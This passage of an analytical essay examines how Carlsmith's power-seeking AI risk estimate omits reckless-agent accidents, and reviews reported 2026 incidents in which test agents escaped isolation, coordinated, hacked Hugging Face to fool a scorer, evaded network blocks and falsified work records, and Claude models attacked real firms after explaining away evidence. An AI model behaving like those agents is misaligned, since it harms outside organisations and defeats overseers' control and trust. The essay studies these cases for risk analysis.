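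Neither Carlsmith's report nor the figures recorded for the twelve reviewers include a separate value for *q*. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two in the same way for scenarios outside the premises, but that addition is for power-seeking. Lifland's two figures set an upper limit on the share from accidents. He gives 30% for the six premises and 35–40% for any AI catastrophe. If accidents accounted for the whole gap, they would make up 14–25% of the larger figure, and *q* would average about 7–14% across the other endings. If any of the gap is for something else, his value for accidents must be lower.

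### Two reasons to lower the same premise

Applying one value of *q* to every reviewer ignores that a reason to doubt that AI systems will take over may also be a reason to doubt that they will cause fatal accidents.

If a reviewer agrees with Carlsmith except on premise 3, the difficulty of PS-alignment, and lowers its probability from 40% to 20%, the six-premise estimate halves to 2.6%. The chance that the first two premises hold but the third fails rises from 31.2% to 41.6%. The effect on total risk depends on why the reviewer made the change.

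One possible reason is that developers will learn to train power-seeking out of their systems. They might penalise every attempt to acquire money, make unauthorised copies or resist shutdown, while doing little about how the systems treat other hazards. Suppose that *q*₃, the chance of a fatal accident in this ending, is then 3%. Accidents add

0.416 × 0.03 ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2 percentage points. If *q* is zero in the other endings, the total is 3.8% and the omitted share is about a third.

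The reviewer might instead think that alignment is easy in general, so that developers can give a system whatever objectives they intend, including a proper concern for other people's safety. If *q*₃ is only 0.1%, accidents add 0.04 percentage points. The total stays at about 2.6%, and the omitted share is under 2%.

The two versions of this reviewer would give identical answers about all six premises and report the same estimate, but the good news about premise 3 would lower their total risk by different amounts. If *q*₃ was already 3% before the change, the total falls from 6.1% to 3.8%, a reduction of 37%. If *q*₃ was 0.1% throughout, the total falls by almost exactly half, as the six-premise estimate does.

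Garfinkel's credences show the effect at a much lower estimate. He assigns 15% to premise 3 and 20.4% to the ending in which it fails. If *q*₃ were 3%, accidents in that ending would add 0.6 percentage points, more than his whole estimate of 0.4%. If *q*₃ were 0.1%, they would add only 0.02 points.

His reasons fit the higher value a little better but don't settle the matter. He thinks consistent negative feedback could teach a system not to seek power, and it might also teach the system not to take dangerous risks. But developers can often recognise an attempt to copy a system or take money whether or not it succeeds, whereas a reckless experiment usually ends well and finishes the task sooner. Unless developers check how the agent made its decision, their feedback may reward the recklessness they want to prevent.

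Wallace gives premise 3 a credence of 30%, and his reason fits the lower value better. He suspects that understanding an AI system's goals is closely connected with understanding how to build an APS system. If so, developers who can build one will probably also be able to stop it from disregarding harm. This wouldn't prevent honest mistakes, so a *q*₃ of 0.1% assumes both that alignment is easy and that well-aligned systems rarely make mistakes that could kill everyone.

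For both reasons, lowering the probability of premise 3 still reduces total risk. On Carlsmith's figures, a world where premises 1 to 3 are true has about a 25% chance of a power-seeking catastrophe. A lower probability for premise 3 shifts weight from such worlds to ones where PS-alignment is easier and the risk is *q*₃, so total risk falls unless *q*₃ is above about 25%.

Total risk could rise if success with PS-alignment made people less careful. Operators who trusted their systems not to take over might give them access to more dangerous things, which would raise *q*₃ in every world where PS-alignment was easy, including those where it would have been easy anyway. In the example, halving the six-premise estimate would not lower total risk if this extra trust raised *q*₃ from 0.1% to 6.25%. That would be a very large increase, so carelessness would more likely cancel only part of the benefit.

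### Incentives and correction

A low credence in premise 2, the incentives to build APS systems, also does not determine *q*. If the premise is false, nearly all of the work will be done by other kinds of AI, which could differ greatly from one another. If they are narrow programs that give their results to people, who decide what to do, someone may catch a dangerous mistake. If they are agents that plan and run experiments but do not understand what they could gain from controlling people, they could be as reckless as any APS system. In the second case, lowering the credence in premise 2 would move probability from a part of the model that includes some catastrophes to a part that includes none, even though the agents would be no more careful.

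Carlsmith mentions that people might avoid APS systems because of the risks they create. A society that cautious would probably guard its laboratories well too, so *q* should be low. He also expects competition to push towards fuller automation as human workers become more of a bottleneck for faster, more sophisticated systems. The same pressure could remove human checks from an economy of non-APS systems, which would make *q* higher. A reviewer who lowers premise 2 only because planning and strategic awareness don't seem very useful has given no reason to expect *q* to be either low or high.

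The most natural reason to lower the credence in premise 5 applies to both kinds of risk. People who can quickly detect a rogue system, coordinate across countries and repair the damage should also be better at stopping a pandemic that an agent started by accident. This would lower *q* in every ending, including those in which no system ever seeks power. If a reviewer halves Carlsmith's 40% for this reason and also halves *q*, from 1% to 0.5%, the total falls to about 3.1%, but the omitted share stays at about 16%.

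Other reasons to doubt premise 5 apply only to power-seeking. Carlsmith lists several obstacles that a system would face in trying to take control:

- Research and manufacturing need large facilities that are hard to hide.
- Extra computing power may be scarce, and a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars.
- Even a very skilled hacker has to get past the defences of its own time, which other AI systems may have strengthened.
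- Rival power-seeking systems may get in the way.

An agent that already has access to a dangerous pathogen needs none of these resources to release it by mistake. A reviewer who halved the weight on premise 5 because of these obstacles would have no reason to change *q*. With *q* still at 1%, the omitted share would rise to about 27%.

Aschenbrenner, who gives premise 5 only 20%, offers both sorts of reason. Help from other AI systems could limit accidents as well as takeovers. Control over computing hardware could stop a system from running more copies of itself, but it wouldn't stop a virus that had already escaped. He also expects power to be spread among many groups. This may lower the risk of takeover, because one system would find it harder to overcome many independent groups, but raise the risk of accidents, because any of those groups might run a careless agent.

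The superforecasters' 5% for the same premise raises a similar problem. If they chose it because they are generally confident that people respond well to disasters, a *q* of 1% may be too high for them, which would put their omitted share below one half. If they chose it because of the obstacles to seizing power, that reason for lowering *q* doesn't apply. Their median doesn't show which reason mattered more.

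### When accidents change the other premises

The formula treats the risk from power-seeking as fixed and adds the risk from accidents to it. An accident could also happen in the ending that already counts as a catastrophe, but this causes no double counting because the formula adds *q* only in the other six endings. However, if an accident killed everyone before a takeover could happen, power-seeking would not be the cause. With a 1% chance of this in Carlsmith's 5.1% of worlds, about 0.05 percentage points would move from power-seeking to accidents. The total would stay the same, and the omitted share would rise slightly. Preventing power-seeking would also not save all of those worlds, because some would still have the accident.

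Accidents that people survive could matter more, because they could change how likely later power-seeking is to succeed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that when premises 1 to 3 are true, there is a 30% chance of a serious but recoverable accident before any high-impact power-seeking. Suppose also that Carlsmith's credences of 65% and 40% for premises 4 and 5 describe worlds without the accident. The table gives three possible effects of the accident on worlds where it happens.

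| Illustrative effect of the accident | Premise 4 after it | Premise 5 after it | Six-premise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| People take it as a warning | 50% | 30% | 4.5% |
| It weakens society | 65% | 50% | 5.5% |
| People are more alert but less able to respond | 50% | 50% | 5.1% |

By serving as a warning, the accident would lower the estimate by about 0.7 percentage points before rounding, offsetting most of the 0.9 points that fatal accidents add when *q* is 1% in every other ending. Counting more accidents can therefore raise the total while lowering the power-seeking part.

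In principle, Carlsmith's credences should already average over worlds with and without such accidents, so adjusting them again would count the effect twice. But the warnings he discusses are early attempts by weaker systems to seek power, such as lying to people or breaking out of a contained environment. He doesn't say whether he also allowed for lessons from accidents. The second anonymous reviewer noted that human misuse might instead provide the warnings and prompt the responses. Carlsmith also leaves misuse out of his account of how people would learn.

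An accident might be a useful warning about all powerful agents. After one that killed a million people, governments might restrict which systems could run laboratories or control infrastructure, leaving a power-seeking system fewer ways to start gaining power. Carlsmith thinks a frightening failure might lead to international bans, which would lower the probability of premise 4 whether the failure came from power-seeking or carelessness.

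Carlsmith worries that when more capable systems stop misbehaving openly, developers may wrongly conclude that the earlier systems were merely not intelligent enough. But that conclusion could be correct if the earlier failures were mistakes rather than deliberate misbehaviour. Developers would then have a good reason to build more capable systems, which would make fewer mistakes but might be better at seeking power. Training against the visible fault could fail too. In Carlsmith's example, penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. Similarly, an agent penalised for accidents might learn to hide small ones, and developers would lose the evidence they needed to prevent a large one.

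A large accident could weaken the people who would have to resist a takeover. Carlsmith suggests that a misaligned system might behave well for a long time after deployment because openly seeking power would be too risky. It might start seeking power if other misaligned systems disrupted civilisation enough to improve its chances. An accidental pandemic or the collapse of a financial system could create the same opportunity. This could raise the probability of premise 5, and also of premise 4, because seeking power would be worthwhile for more systems.

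Power-seeking can in turn change the risk of accidents. In the 8.1% of worlds where power-seeking does at least a trillion dollars of damage but people keep control, people might ban many autonomous agents, which would reduce *q*₅. Carlsmith imagines that removing every copy of a system might require people to shut down the internet or destroy all computers. That would leave few agents to cause an accident, though society might be less able to survive one from another source. If people instead used accident-prone military systems to fight the power-seeking ones, *q*₅ could be higher than in any other outcome.

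An estimator could handle some of this by giving premises 4 and 5 two credences each, one for worlds with a serious accident and one for worlds without. The estimator would also need to estimate the probability of such an accident if premises 1 to 3 are true, and judge whether society would be more likely to learn from it or be weakened by it.

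## Whether reckless agents already count as power-seeking

The six-premise estimate may already include some reckless agents, depending on how broadly "power-seeking" is defined. Suppose an agent breaks into another laboratory's computers because it needs them to finish an experiment, and would leave at once if anybody told it to. On a broad reading this is power-seeking, because the agent is taking access that nobody meant it to have. On a narrow reading, an agent seeks power only if it resists when people try to take that power away, so this agent doesn't qualify. The broad reading makes the omitted share smaller, because the estimate could then cover more accidents.

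### What Carlsmith's text supports

Carlsmith's list of examples favours the broad reading. It includes breaking out of a contained environment, hacking, and gaining unauthorised capabilities, sources of information or channels of influence. An agent can do all of these without anyone trying to stop it, though other entries, such as resisting shutdown, need an opponent. But he says only that examples "might include" these things, so the list isn't a definition.

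The definition leaves some room for the narrow reading because it refers to efforts to "gain and maintain" power, which could mean that an agent has to do both. But in the grid example, gaining power and keeping it appear as alternatives, either of which would apparently be enough, and the example of gaining it is hacking purely for the sake of a task.

An agent that doesn't value power for its own sake can still count as power-seeking, because instrumental convergence is about agents that seek power as a means to other goals. Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking".

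The narrow reading fits his reasons for worrying better than it fits his definition, because his containment argument depends on the system not resisting. An agent that breaks into a computer and then leaves when told to may do a lot of damage first, but people can correct it much as they would the faulty grid system.

A footnote in Carlsmith's report addresses almost exactly this problem, using an example suggested by Ben Garfinkel of a robot policeman that pins down the wrong person but otherwise remains willing to follow human instructions. Carlsmith counts this as misaligned power-seeking, though not an especially worrying case as an existential risk, and says he won't try to narrow the term further. He adds that power-seeking seems most dangerous when a system uses its advanced capabilities for it. For example, a great hacker who writes badly is less of a threat if he seeks power through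 journalism than through hacking.

So he knew that his definition included obedient systems, and he kept it. The broad reading better fits what he wrote. Premise 4 then helps exclude the harmless cases by requiring that the power-seeking have a high impact.

Even the broad reading adds only agents that exceed their permissions in pursuit of their goals. It leaves out reckless agents that already have all the access they need and agents that exceed their permissions by mistake.

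### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The agents escaped, reached the internet, and got into Hugging Face's systems by using exposed credentials and flaws in those systems. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

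OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

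Many of these agents had tasks that they could not complete honestly. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents also joined in more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

The two reports differ about what the agents wanted. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications in detail, and they say the two motives were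 often hard to separate. On either account, the agents broke into another company's computers to do better on a test.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the secret answers that the test asked for, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. The scorer did neither, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Their false belief made the attack pointless but not innocent, because they knew they were cheating and were wrong about what they needed to do to get away with it.

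One agent noted in its written reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Another wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible, its peers were taking part, and it should continue. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to join because the activity was malicious, and another that chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. They found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

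OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, so those actions count as misaligned power-seeking on the broad reading. The agents escaped from a contained environment, hacked, and gained unauthorised access because they prioritised passing the test over following its rules.

Some of them also wanted more access than their own tasks called for. Of the 100 agents whose reasoning the model classified, 66 showed a broader interest in getting shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 wanted to help other agents or strengthen the group. One reasoned that general-purpose capabilities could be useful to its peers, and such capabilities are close to power in Carlsmith's sense.

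### Whether the agents resisted correction

The evidence for power-seeking in the narrow sense is weaker. Many agents gave up their own chances of success to help the others. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that volunteered, sometimes under pressure from other agents, for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks or end their runs. One had a very large budget left and worried about wasting it, but eventually agreed the sacrifice was rational. An agent determined to keep itself running would presumably have refused.

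The agents could still be seeking power as a group. In another footnote, Carlsmith extends the usual list of instrumental goals to include the survival and resources of other agents whose objectives are similar enough to the agent's own. An agent that ends its own run so that hundreds of others can learn how to cheat might be pursuing such a goal. When one early organiser was running out of budget, it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, which later directed much of the group's work.

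When Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, the few still running offered little resistance. One considered creating a new credential but decided to wait. Another thought the service was overloaded and waited too. A third told the others that the credential no longer worked. This is mildly reassuring, but at least one of these agents didn't realise that anyone had deliberately shut it out. Most of the other agents had stopped the day before, probably because something outside the test ended their runs, so they had no chance to accept or resist correction.

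The agents accepted automatic barriers much less readily. They looked for ways round Hugging Face's checks for bots and exposed credentials, and round OpenAI's restrictions on internet access. Whether this counts on the narrow reading depends on what "correction" means. A network block enforces an earlier human decision about what an agent may do, and getting round the block defeats that decision. But the agent is gaining new access, and it may still obey a person who tells it to stop.

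The agents' attempts to falsify records come closer to resistance. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their work, and about 7% produced false entries, all of which appeared to the investigators to be small, obvious tests. Carlsmith's list includes manipulating attempts to monitor a system. But the agents were nearly always trying to fool the automatic scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. The same techniques could be used against people, so the two cases differ more in what the agents aim to do than in what they are able to do.

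OpenAI's earlier attempts at correction also failed, although no single agent defied them. In late June, agents took control of an internal server that supplied software packages, and one created an account there that would let it keep its access. On 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials, and over that day and the next it blocked the routes they had used. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents in the new tests had found another way to communicate and reach the internet. A series of agents that would each have accepted being switched off could therefore keep recovering the same kind of access, which might be nearly as bad as resistance for the people trying to contain them.

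There are several reasons to be cautious about these findings. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They used the publicly released model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had supplied about 5% of the agents in the incident, and they warn that it made errors and may have given too charitable a picture. Their inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

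### What Anthropic's models believed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six runs, making up three incidents, in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of a total of three outside organisations. In each case, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access and was asked to find a hidden piece of information on another machine. It did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment.

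A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is fictional has made a mistake, and the estimate excludes mistakes on either reading. But the three models responded differently when they saw evidence that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of them, could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It eventually recognised that the system was real in all four of these runs, but never stopped for that reason. Anthropic later says that models carried on after recognising a real system because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its account describes Opus 4.7 deciding this in only two of the four runs. In the other two, it looks more like an agent that knows it may be doing harm and doesn't give the harm enough weight.

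Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so it was available. Early in the run, the model reasoned that this would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if it was on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. It did not return to the question, even when real machines began installing the package. It had also tried and failed to get money for a phone number it needed to open an account.

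This is the hardest of the incidents to classify. The model's final belief was false, so its behaviour looks like a mistake. But it had explained away good evidence of the truth and then stopped checking, which let it continue its task. If its training had rewarded finishing tasks more than checking whether they were safe, a problem with its objectives could have produced the false belief. Anthropic says the model went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

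The third model, which Anthropic was using for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being told to.

The table applies both readings to the incidents and to the robot policeman.

| Case | Likely source of the behaviour | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
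|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Objectives: they knew the attack was out of bounds | Yes | Not shown |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A mistake at first, then partly its objectives | Probably, once it knew | No sign of it |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A false belief that it did too little to check | Unclear | No sign of it |
| Anthropic's research model | A mistake, until it stopped | No | No |
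| Robot policeman | Objectives, by assumption | Yes | No |

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. That description seems fair for the research model but generous for Opus 4.7, and an agent can be reckless without having a goal of its own. The company notes that the newest model behaved best, but also that three incidents in different settings are not a controlled comparison.

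### Whether unclear instructions explain the behaviour

These incidents could reflect the instructions more than the agents. An agent told to finish a task, but given no permitted way to do so, may reasonably be unsure whether finishing the task or staying within its permissions matters more. If this confusion explains the break-ins, clearer instructions should prevent most of them, and the break-ins are weak evidence about the agents' objectives.

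The explanation fits Anthropic's models best. Their instructions gave false information about internet access and set no limits on where to look for the hidden information. Anthropic thinks clearly stating which systems were in bounds would probably have kept its models off the internet altogether.

It works less well for Hugging Face. The instructions there told each agent to use only one specified flaw and said it would fail if it used another approach. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked hard to get around it. They may have been unsure how much the rule mattered compared with success, but they understood what it said.

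After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into out-of-bounds infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. Those instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The result shows that instructions matter a great deal, but not that the agents had been confused, because a firm reminder can also change the behaviour of an agent that knows the rules and would otherwise ignore them. OpenAI changed the software along with the instructions, and its report gives only the relative fall, not how often the model still broke out.

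Examples from training suggest that the problem also occurs outside hacking tests. One agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine, and used that control to change the time. Another agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. Both agents took much more access than anyone had intended, even though their tasks were ordinary.

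OpenAI says that training rewarded the agents in cases like these, which can make the behaviour more common. It also says that such probing increased during one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. This makes confusion a less complete explanation. An impossible task may at first prompt an agent to look for another route, but if training rewards it for finding one, it may learn to look for such routes more often. OpenAI adds that people sometimes want a capable agent to find a shortcut, so developers can't simply penalise every unexpected solution.

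A cleaner test would give agents tasks they can complete, tell them plainly that staying within bounds matters more than success, and leave an unauthorised shortcut open. Testing the narrow reading as well would require telling the agents to give up their access partway through and seeing whether they did. Neither the attack on Hugging Face nor Anthropic's incidents included such an order.

### How the evidence has changed since 2023

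Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* draws on a literature review, a database of examples she compiled, and interviews with six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, none of them sceptics. In 2023 she found no public example of an AI system engaging in misaligned power-seeking. The evidence consisted mainly of demonstrations in very simple environments and of theory, including proofs that power-seeking is the best policy under most reward functions in certain mathematical models.

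Some language models had given answers suggesting that they would pursue resources or avoid shutdown. Hadshar pointed out that saying this is different from doing it, and that the models might have been imitating their training data. She suggested that systems might not yet be capable or goal-directed enough to seek power.

She found much stronger evidence for specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective without doing what people intended. For example, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent didn't finish the race. It drove in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly, crashing and catching fire. This behavior is misaligned but isn't power-seeking on either reading.

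The attack on Hugging Face connects these two lines of evidence. The agents were gaming a test, as the boat had gamed its race, but they were capable enough to see that more access might help them do it. On the broad reading, the attack is the kind of example that Hadshar could not find, and it happened in a real company's systems. On the narrow reading, the incidents of 2026 still provide no such example, because none of them clearly involved an agent fighting to keep power that people were trying to take away.

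### What the incidents can show about scale

None of this comes close to showing that such agents could cause an existential catastrophe. Breaking into a company's servers is far less serious than doing a trillion dollars of damage, let alone permanently disempowering humanity. The agents' interest in power was also tied to the test. The agent that had directed much of the group's work lost interest in Hugging Face once others failed to find any link between the company's systems and the test. An agent with a more general desire for control would presumably have stayed interested.

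The incidents bear on Carlsmith's expectation that people will notice and correct failures when no system is resisting them. The agents made little effort to hide from people, yet the failures went unrecognised for weeks or months. In late May, OpenAI staff saw an agent using an improvised message board and forbidden internet access. In June, after an alert, staff traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but the company did not find it until late July, and neither of the two affected organisations it had reached had noticed anything.

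People would probably watch an agent with access to dangerous pathogens more closely than one taking a software test. AI companies also responded once they understood what had happened. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and OpenAI began strengthening the isolation and monitoring of its research systems. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the Hugging Face investigators calls the attack a major warning but adds that it might be the last one people get. If so, the attack is less reassuring for premise 4 than the first of many warnings would be.

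### How each reading changes premises 3 and 4

Premise 3 is about the difficulty of practical PS-alignment. On the broad reading, a system is not practically PS-aligned if it deliberately takes unauthorised access even once while in use. This standard is very demanding. Even if better instructions cut the rate of such behaviour from one task in 100 to one in 10,000, a system that carries out a million tasks would still overstep about 100 times. The 2026 incidents therefore give some reason to raise the probability of premise 3 on the broad reading, although they happened in tests without the usual safeguards. On the narrow reading, they give little reason to change it in either direction.

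But anyone who raises the probability of premise 3 for this reason should usually lower that of premise 4. The broad reading adds cases in which systems overstep their permissions but accept correction, and such systems are less likely to do a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power.

To see the effect, suppose that Carlsmith's credences fit the narrow reading, and that the broad reading raises premise 3 from 40% to 60%. In the added worlds, suppose there is a 15% chance of high-impact power-seeking, and then a 10% chance that it leads to disempowerment. The new credence for premise 4 is

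(0.40 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.15) / 0.60 ≈ 0.48.

| | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 3 | 40% | 60% |
| Premise 4 | 65% | 48% |
| Premise 5 | 40% | 37% |
| Six-premise estimate | 5.1% | 5.3% |

*The figures for the added worlds are illustrative; the other premises keep Carlsmith's credences.*

The estimate hardly changes. Someone who raised premise 3 to 60% without adjusting the later premises would get 7.7%, a large increase in risk that comes only from the change of definition. Carlsmith's text suggests that he already had the broad reading in mind when he chose 40%. If so, a reader who prefers the narrow reading should lower premise 3 and raise premise 4.

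The broad reading could have a larger effect on premise 4 if agents that exceed their permissions often cause very expensive accidents. Suppose an agent breaks into a laboratory to finish a task and carelessly releases a pathogen, and the outbreak costs $5 trillion. One could argue that premise 4 is then true on the broad reading, because power-seeking caused the damage, but it isn't true on the narrow reading.

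If the same outbreak killed everyone, however, the estimate might still exclude it. Premise 5 requires the *power-seeking* to grow until it disempowers nearly all of humanity, but here the agent's power stopped growing once it was inside the laboratory, and only the disease spread. To include this catastrophe, a reader would also have to interpret premise 5 loosely, as covering any disaster in which power-seeking played some part.

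## Estimates that define the catastrophe more broadly

Subtracting a narrow estimate from a broader one could show how much risk the narrow one leaves out. If a group gave 5% to catastrophe from power-seeking AI and 8% to catastrophe from any unintended AI behaviour, the narrow estimate would omit three eighths of the broader risk. But this works only if the same people give both estimates, the deadlines match and the two outcomes are equally bad. The published estimates that come closest to meeting these conditions fail at least one of them, and usually more.

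### Superforecasters on out-of-control AGI

The nearest match comes from Good Judgment's superforecasters. Open Philanthropy commissioned them to review Carlsmith's report and also to forecast when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to ruin humanity's future. Assuming that AGI exists by 2070, they estimated the chance that by 2200 humanity will have gone extinct, or had its future potential drastically curtailed, "due to loss of control of AGI". Their median in May 2023 was 6%, compared with the 1% they gave to all six of Carlsmith's premises coming true by 2070.

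Much of this gap comes from the assumption about AGI. The forecasters gave AGI only a 40% chance of existing by 2070, so their probability for AGI by then *and* a catastrophe by 2200 was about

0.40 × 0.06 = 0.024,

or 2.4%. (Multiplying medians is only approximate, as their answers on the six premises showed.) That removes 3.6 of the 5 percentage points between the two figures.

The extra 130 years could account for the rest. The forecasters did not say how they would spread the 6% over time, but another group of superforecasters answered a similar question for two dates. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar reports that this group, also assuming AGI by 2070, gave human extinction a 1% chance by 2100 and a 3% chance by 2200. If Good Judgment's forecasters spread their risk in the same way, 2 percentage points of their 6% would fall before 2100. Multiplying that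 by 40% gives 0.8%, slightly less than their answer on the six premises, so the difference in wording would not be needed to explain the gap.

AI experts who answered the same two questions gave 6% and 7%, so they expected nearly all of the risk to come before 2100. Applying their ratio would lower the 2.4% only to about 2.1%, leaving a gap of roughly one percentage point. Neither group's pattern reliably shows what Good Judgment's forecasters believed. The superforecasters in the other group were much more doubtful about the technology, giving AGI a 13% chance by 2070 according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. Their extinction question also named no cause, so a nuclear war would have counted.

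Some of the other differences have the opposite effect. Good Judgment's forecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, twice their figure for AGI. Carlsmith's premises can therefore all hold without AGI, and the 2.4% estimate excludes those cases.

It is also unclear whether "loss of control" covers reckless agents. If an agent releases self-copying machines but switches itself off as soon as anyone asks, its operators lose control of the machines but not of the agent. The phrase fits even less well when a research agent misjudges an experiment while doing the work it was given. Some forecasters may have counted such cases and others not, so even a clear difference between the two answers wouldn't measure the risk of accidents.

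Hadshar lists "Future Fund, 2070, 5.8%" near Carlsmith's 5%, but the two forecasts are probably less alike than they look, because the Future Fund's 2070 is probably a deadline for AGI, and the catastrophe could come later. The Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave a 15% chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. It also gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and 60% by 2100. A straight line between those dates gives about 39% by 2070, and 39% of 15% is 5.8%, so this is probably where the number comes from.

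In 2022, 11 members of a forecasting group that Lifland helped to start gave an aggregate probability of 25% to a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and 38% to an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070. The second figure covers every kind of AI catastrophe. Lifland gave most weight to takeover but said other kinds were a non-negligible consideration for him.

Only the 38% assumes AGI by 2070, so the 13-point difference does not measure the omitted share. The group gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100, so its figure for 2070 should lie in between. Without the assumption, the 38% would fall to between 12% and 28%, a range that includes the 25%. The 25% also excludes worlds where some catastrophe happens before APS systems exist, which could include an accident with a weaker agent.

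### The Persuasion Tournament

The superforecasters and AI experts whose answers for 2100 and 2200 appear above had taken part in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose questions allowed a wider range of causes than Carlsmith's premises do. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, or extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. The superforecasters' median estimates for 2100 were 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, and the AI experts' were 12% and 3%.

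Hadshar lists "Carlsmith, 2070, ~14%" beside the catastrophe forecasts. A footnote explains that the figure is the probability that Carlsmith's first four premises are all true, 13.5% before rounding. Together, those premises mean that misaligned power-seeking causes at least $1 trillion of damage, which might not kill anyone. The tournament's catastrophe is the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. Because the 14% is for a much milder event with a more restricted cause and an earlier deadline, comparing it with the tournament's 2.13% or 12% doesn't show the effect of counting only power-seeking systems. Hadshar does warn readers that the other forecasts may use different definitions and dates.

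Carlsmith's 5% appears beside the extinction forecasts, which are a better match but still not a close one. The tournament's question could include accidents, but it left out futures in which people survive and permanently lose control, which Carlsmith's estimate includes. An estimate that counts more causes can therefore be lower. One reader of a later study by the institute guessed that human extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. If only a fifth of Carlsmith's power-seeking catastrophes killed everyone, his 5.1% would become about 1% for extinction. Adding another 1% for accidents that killed everyone would bring the total to 2%, well below his original figure even though accidents would make up half of the risk.

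Even when a question allows for accidents, the people answering may not think about them. The tournament's teams wrote down their main arguments, and one argument for low risk was that AI systems won't have ill intent. That is a reason to expect fewer hostile takeovers, but a reckless agent could cause a catastrophe without ill intent. Other teams discussed one way accidents could happen, disagreeing about whether people would hand critical systems to AI because it was more efficient or refuse because it was dangerous. The medians don't show how much either argument affected the forecasts.

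People can also lose track of what an estimate covers in conversation. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, first gives 6% and 1% as the experts' and superforecasters' figures for human extinction from *any* source. He later recalls them as the figures for AI. A reader who commented on *Existential risk from AI survey results* was more careful, listing ten published estimates and noting that Carlsmith's covered one type of scenario before 2070 and that Rohin Shah's covered only AI systems working against humans. The reader still compared the numbers, but warned that the comparison should be taken with a great deal of salt.

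### Surveys that divide the risk by cause

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, comes much closer to measuring the omitted share. The study brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in spring 2023. The concerned participants were domain experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. By the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

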